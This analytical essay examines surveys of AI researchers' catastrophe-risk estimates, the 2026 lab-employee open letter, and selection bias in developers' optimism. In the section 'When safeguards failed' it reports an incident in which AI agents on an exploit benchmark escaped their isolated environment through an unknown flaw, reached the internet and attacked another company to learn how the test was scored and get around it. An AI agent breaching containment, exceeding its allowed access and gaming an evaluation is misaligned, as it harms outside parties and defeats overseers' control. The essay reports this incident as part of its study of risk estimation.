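Surveys avoid some of these problems because the answers are anonymous and everyone gets the same question. The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known series, with surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which questioned 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. One group of 1,321 estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Their median answer was 5 per cent and their mean 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

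AI Impacts collected the next set of answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18.3 per cent. The median had doubled from 5 per cent, while the mean had hardly changed. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5 to 10.

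Changing the wording of a survey question can shift forecasts more than a year of news does. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance for 2098. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, and Portfolio says the researchers who ran the survey couldn't fully explain the 56-year gap. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the extinction question in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts has replied to its critics that misunderstandings have made the method look weaker than it is.

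Only about 10 per cent of the researchers invited in 2024 replied. Worried people may be more likely to answer a survey about AI's future, or less likely because they are too busy. A survey at a public event at Harvard University suggests how much self-selection could matter. The audience answered nearly the same extinction question before the event, and their mean was 50.5 per cent, three times the researchers' mean in 2023. The surveyors attributed the difference partly to who chose to come, and partly to changed wording and AI's progress in the meantime.

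Other surveys use weaker definitions of disaster. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. They gave 18 of these a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if things continue as they are, but a financial loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe. With pragmatic safeguards the number fell to five, so these experts, like Amodei, think the danger depends on what people do. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a survey of 103 researchers in October 2026. Nearly 40 per cent wanted the development of the most advanced systems to slow down, and 48.5 per cent expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

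The most useful result for the question of who goes ahead is how widely researchers differ. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that, in December 2024, a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1 per cent or less and a quarter put it at 25 per cent or more. Suppose five of them, picked at random, each ran an AI company. The chance that none of the five came from the lowest quarter would be 0.75⁵, or 24 per cent, so there would be a 76 per cent chance that at least one put the risk at 1 per cent or less. Differences this large could easily produce a nearly unworried developer, even if researchers as a group were not too optimistic.

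The company heads who have given figures don't look unusually optimistic. Amodei's 25 per cent would place him among the most worried quarter of the researchers, and Elon Musk's "up to 20 per cent", reported by Axios, is twice the researchers' median. But a company head who thinks the risk is close to zero has less reason to announce a number, so those who give figures may be a worried minority.

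The surveys also do not show what staff at the leading companies think. According to its report, the 2024 survey probably under-represents them, because their companies now publish less at the conferences and journals it sampled from. Nobody seems to have asked the same question of people who joined a laboratory, people who turned down an offer and people who left.

### Who signs, who stays and who leaves

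The July 2026 open letter signed by AI company employees is the nearest thing to a count of opinion inside those companies. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reports a tally by Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signatures from each company by its headcount on LinkedIn. The share who signed was 9.8 per cent at Anthropic (546 of 5,567), 3.3 per cent at OpenAI (350 of 10,473) and 1.9 per cent at Google and DeepMind (199 of 10,219).

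Coxon's account fits this order. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it well but were locked in a race. People may also have chosen companies that suited beliefs they already held. In his November essay, Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice it was known for. A comparison of staff at two companies would therefore partly measure whom each had attracted, rather than how working there affects people's beliefs.

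However, a signature is only a rough measure of worry. Anthropic's chief executive and several of its founders signed, so an employee there ran little risk by signing. The letter also requested less than a slowdown, asking only that the US government support work on tools for pacing AI development in case they are needed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that signatories disagreed with one another. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response.

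People who leave AI companies and speak about their concerns are a small, self-selected group. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) counted at least ten who had quit the biggest companies over grave concerns by June 2025. Palisade's interviews are also a selected sample, as the organisers acknowledge. They approached people through their own contacts, those with something to say were most likely to agree, and safety teams are over-represented.

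The interviews are still useful for the speakers' stated reasons. Nanda considers a 10 per cent chance of extinction absurdly high, but says he would leave only if he stopped believing that his work directly reduces the danger. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Irving believes that companies overestimate how much their situation is a pure coordination problem, and that they could simply stop on their own.

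These three agree that the danger is serious but differ over how much good a careful person can do by taking part. People's estimates of that good probably determine who joins or founds a laboratory more than their estimates of the overall risk do, so selection would act on them. If a hundred worried researchers each make an honest but noisy guess at how much they would help, the ones who join will on average have guessed too high. No survey has measured these estimates, and they would be even harder to check than estimates of the risk itself.

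Companies' sacrifices are better evidence of what they believe than statements their staff have signed. Thezvi reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July, Sam Altman said on a podcast that OpenAI had at least partly halted to deal with the problem. OpenAI gave something up by halting, but it did so after a public failure, when carrying on as before would also have harmed it. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that outside evaluators have since begun work inside the company. The claim about evaluators will be easier to check than the one about sacrifices, which is his own account.

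The noise account implies that developers' risk estimates should converge once they know each other's. The letter might have offered a test of this. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to help make it common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate, and Amodei and Altman had both called for a slower pace by mid-September. But OpenAI had disclosed the attack only a week before the letter appeared (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Amodei and Altman could have changed their minds because of their colleagues' opinions or because of the attack, which Amodei gives as one of his two reasons.

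### When safeguards failed

The attack is also one of the few cases in which we can compare a developer's expectation of safety with what happened. OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, which measures whether AI agents can exploit flaws in real software, and had made at least one of the models less likely to refuse such work. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment. According to The Decoder, they found a previously unknown flaw in one of its components, reached a machine with internet access, and worked out that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might hold the solutions.

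OpenAI's researchers did not know about the break-in while the test was running, according to a *Bloomberg* report cited by Insider.gr. OpenAI later invited the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate. According to SMARTmania, they found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and to get around it.

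Someone at OpenAI had clearly overrated the environment's safety. But a single failure doesn't show that the company's safety estimates are generally too high, just as one disappointing railway proves little about railway forecasts in general. According to Insider.gr, other developers soon disclosed similar cases, and Amodei acknowledged less severe ones at Anthropic. These cases are also a selected sample, because a company has reason to report an environment only if it leaked.

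Suppose a company runs 1,000 such tests and correctly estimates that each environment has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking. About five will leak. The public will hear only about those five, which the company had called 99.5 per cent safe, and will conclude that its estimates are worthless, while an auditor who knows about all 1,000 will find them accurate. If 20 had leaked, the auditor would find the estimates far too optimistic. However, many tests may run in the same environment, so a single flaw can cause several leaks and the count can overstate how often the estimates were wrong.

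Selection can also make the estimates too hopeful before anything leaks. A company runs a test only if the environment looks safe enough, so it will tend to use environments whose safety it has overrated. Unlike a rejected railway, a rejected environment can still be checked. The company could pay hackers to try to break out of a random sample of proposed environments, including rejected ones. If its estimates were too hopeful even for the rejected ones, that would point to shared optimism or a faulty method.

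Amodei took the outside view when he wrote that every company should act as if the attack had happened to it, and that it would be a mistake to treat it as one company's failure. A company taking the inside view would instead list the ways its safeguards differ from OpenAI's. Some of those differences may be real, but the published incidents can't show which company is safer unless each company also reports how many tests it ran.

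### Which tests the evidence allows

The table applies the tests for separating selection from optimism to estimates of the risk of a catastrophe and of the chance that a test environment will hold. The second column describes what exists now, and the third describes what companies could do with their own records.

| Test | Risk of catastrophe | Safety of test environments |
|---|---|---|
| Error among options that went ahead | Impossible, since the true risk is unknown | Count every test, not only the leaks |
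| Error among rejected options | Impossible | Attack rejected environments |
| Options picked by lottery | None exist | Attack a random sample |
| Error as the share accepted falls | Impossible | Compare periods with stricter and looser approval |
| Error as the true payoff rises | Impossible | Compare the estimates with how long attackers need to break out |
| Forecasts that played no part in the choice | Partly possible, with forecasts of AI progress | Check forecasts of how long the tests take |
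| Fresh estimates after the choice | Partly possible, with repeated surveys and statements | Have a second team review the environment |
| The same person's next estimate | Not yet tried | Have each reviewer record her odds |

Forecasts of AI progress give the clearest result. In AI Impacts' surveys, researchers forecast the year by which machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task. That year was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. All three revisions moved the date earlier. If the forecasts were right on average, a revision would be about as likely to move it later, and three in a row toward an earlier date would happen about one time in eight. That is weak evidence by itself, but the total shift of 19 years is large.

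Comments on the July letter support the same conclusion. Stephanie Chan of Google wrote on the letter's website that the speed of AI progress kept surprising her every few months, however often she updated her predictions. Matthew Rahtz, also of Google, called the recent pace a shock even after three years of evaluating what AI can do.

Researchers seem to have predicted AI too late. Selection doesn't explain this error, because the field attracts people who expect rapid progress. A hopeful temperament doesn't explain it well either, because people excited about AI should also lean towards early dates. Researchers may have extrapolated too cautiously. The error still matters for safety, because a developer who expected decades to prepare will have overestimated the chance of being ready.

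New estimates of the danger itself are harder to interpret. The median estimate rose between the two surveys, and Amodei's rose until 2025. Steady rises after developers chose to build AI would suggest that they were too optimistic from the start, not just unlucky in their first estimate. But two surveys and Amodei's interviews are too little evidence to tell, the questions changed, and everyone was reacting to the same advances in AI.

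Researchers could easily ask staff at AI companies, and people who had turned down jobs there, to each estimate the odds of a dozen events that are unrelated to AI and will be settled within a year. If the staff were too hopeful about those events as well, temperament would be a likely reason for their views on AI. If they were no more hopeful than the others about those events but thought AI safer, a different prior or their own stake would be a more likely reason.

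Waiting will separate the extreme estimates from the moderate ones, but only slowly. Williams's 70 per cent estimate implies a 30 per cent chance of three years without a catastrophe, while a 10 per cent risk spread evenly over a decade implies a 97 per cent chance. If governments and companies did nothing to slow AI and those three years passed without a catastrophe, the evidence would be about three to one against Williams's figure. Ten years without a catastrophe would be 90 per cent likely if the ten-year risk is 10 per cent, and 75 per cent likely if it is 25 per cent. Someone who had thought those two figures equally plausible would therefore move only from 50 to 55 per cent in favour of the lower one.
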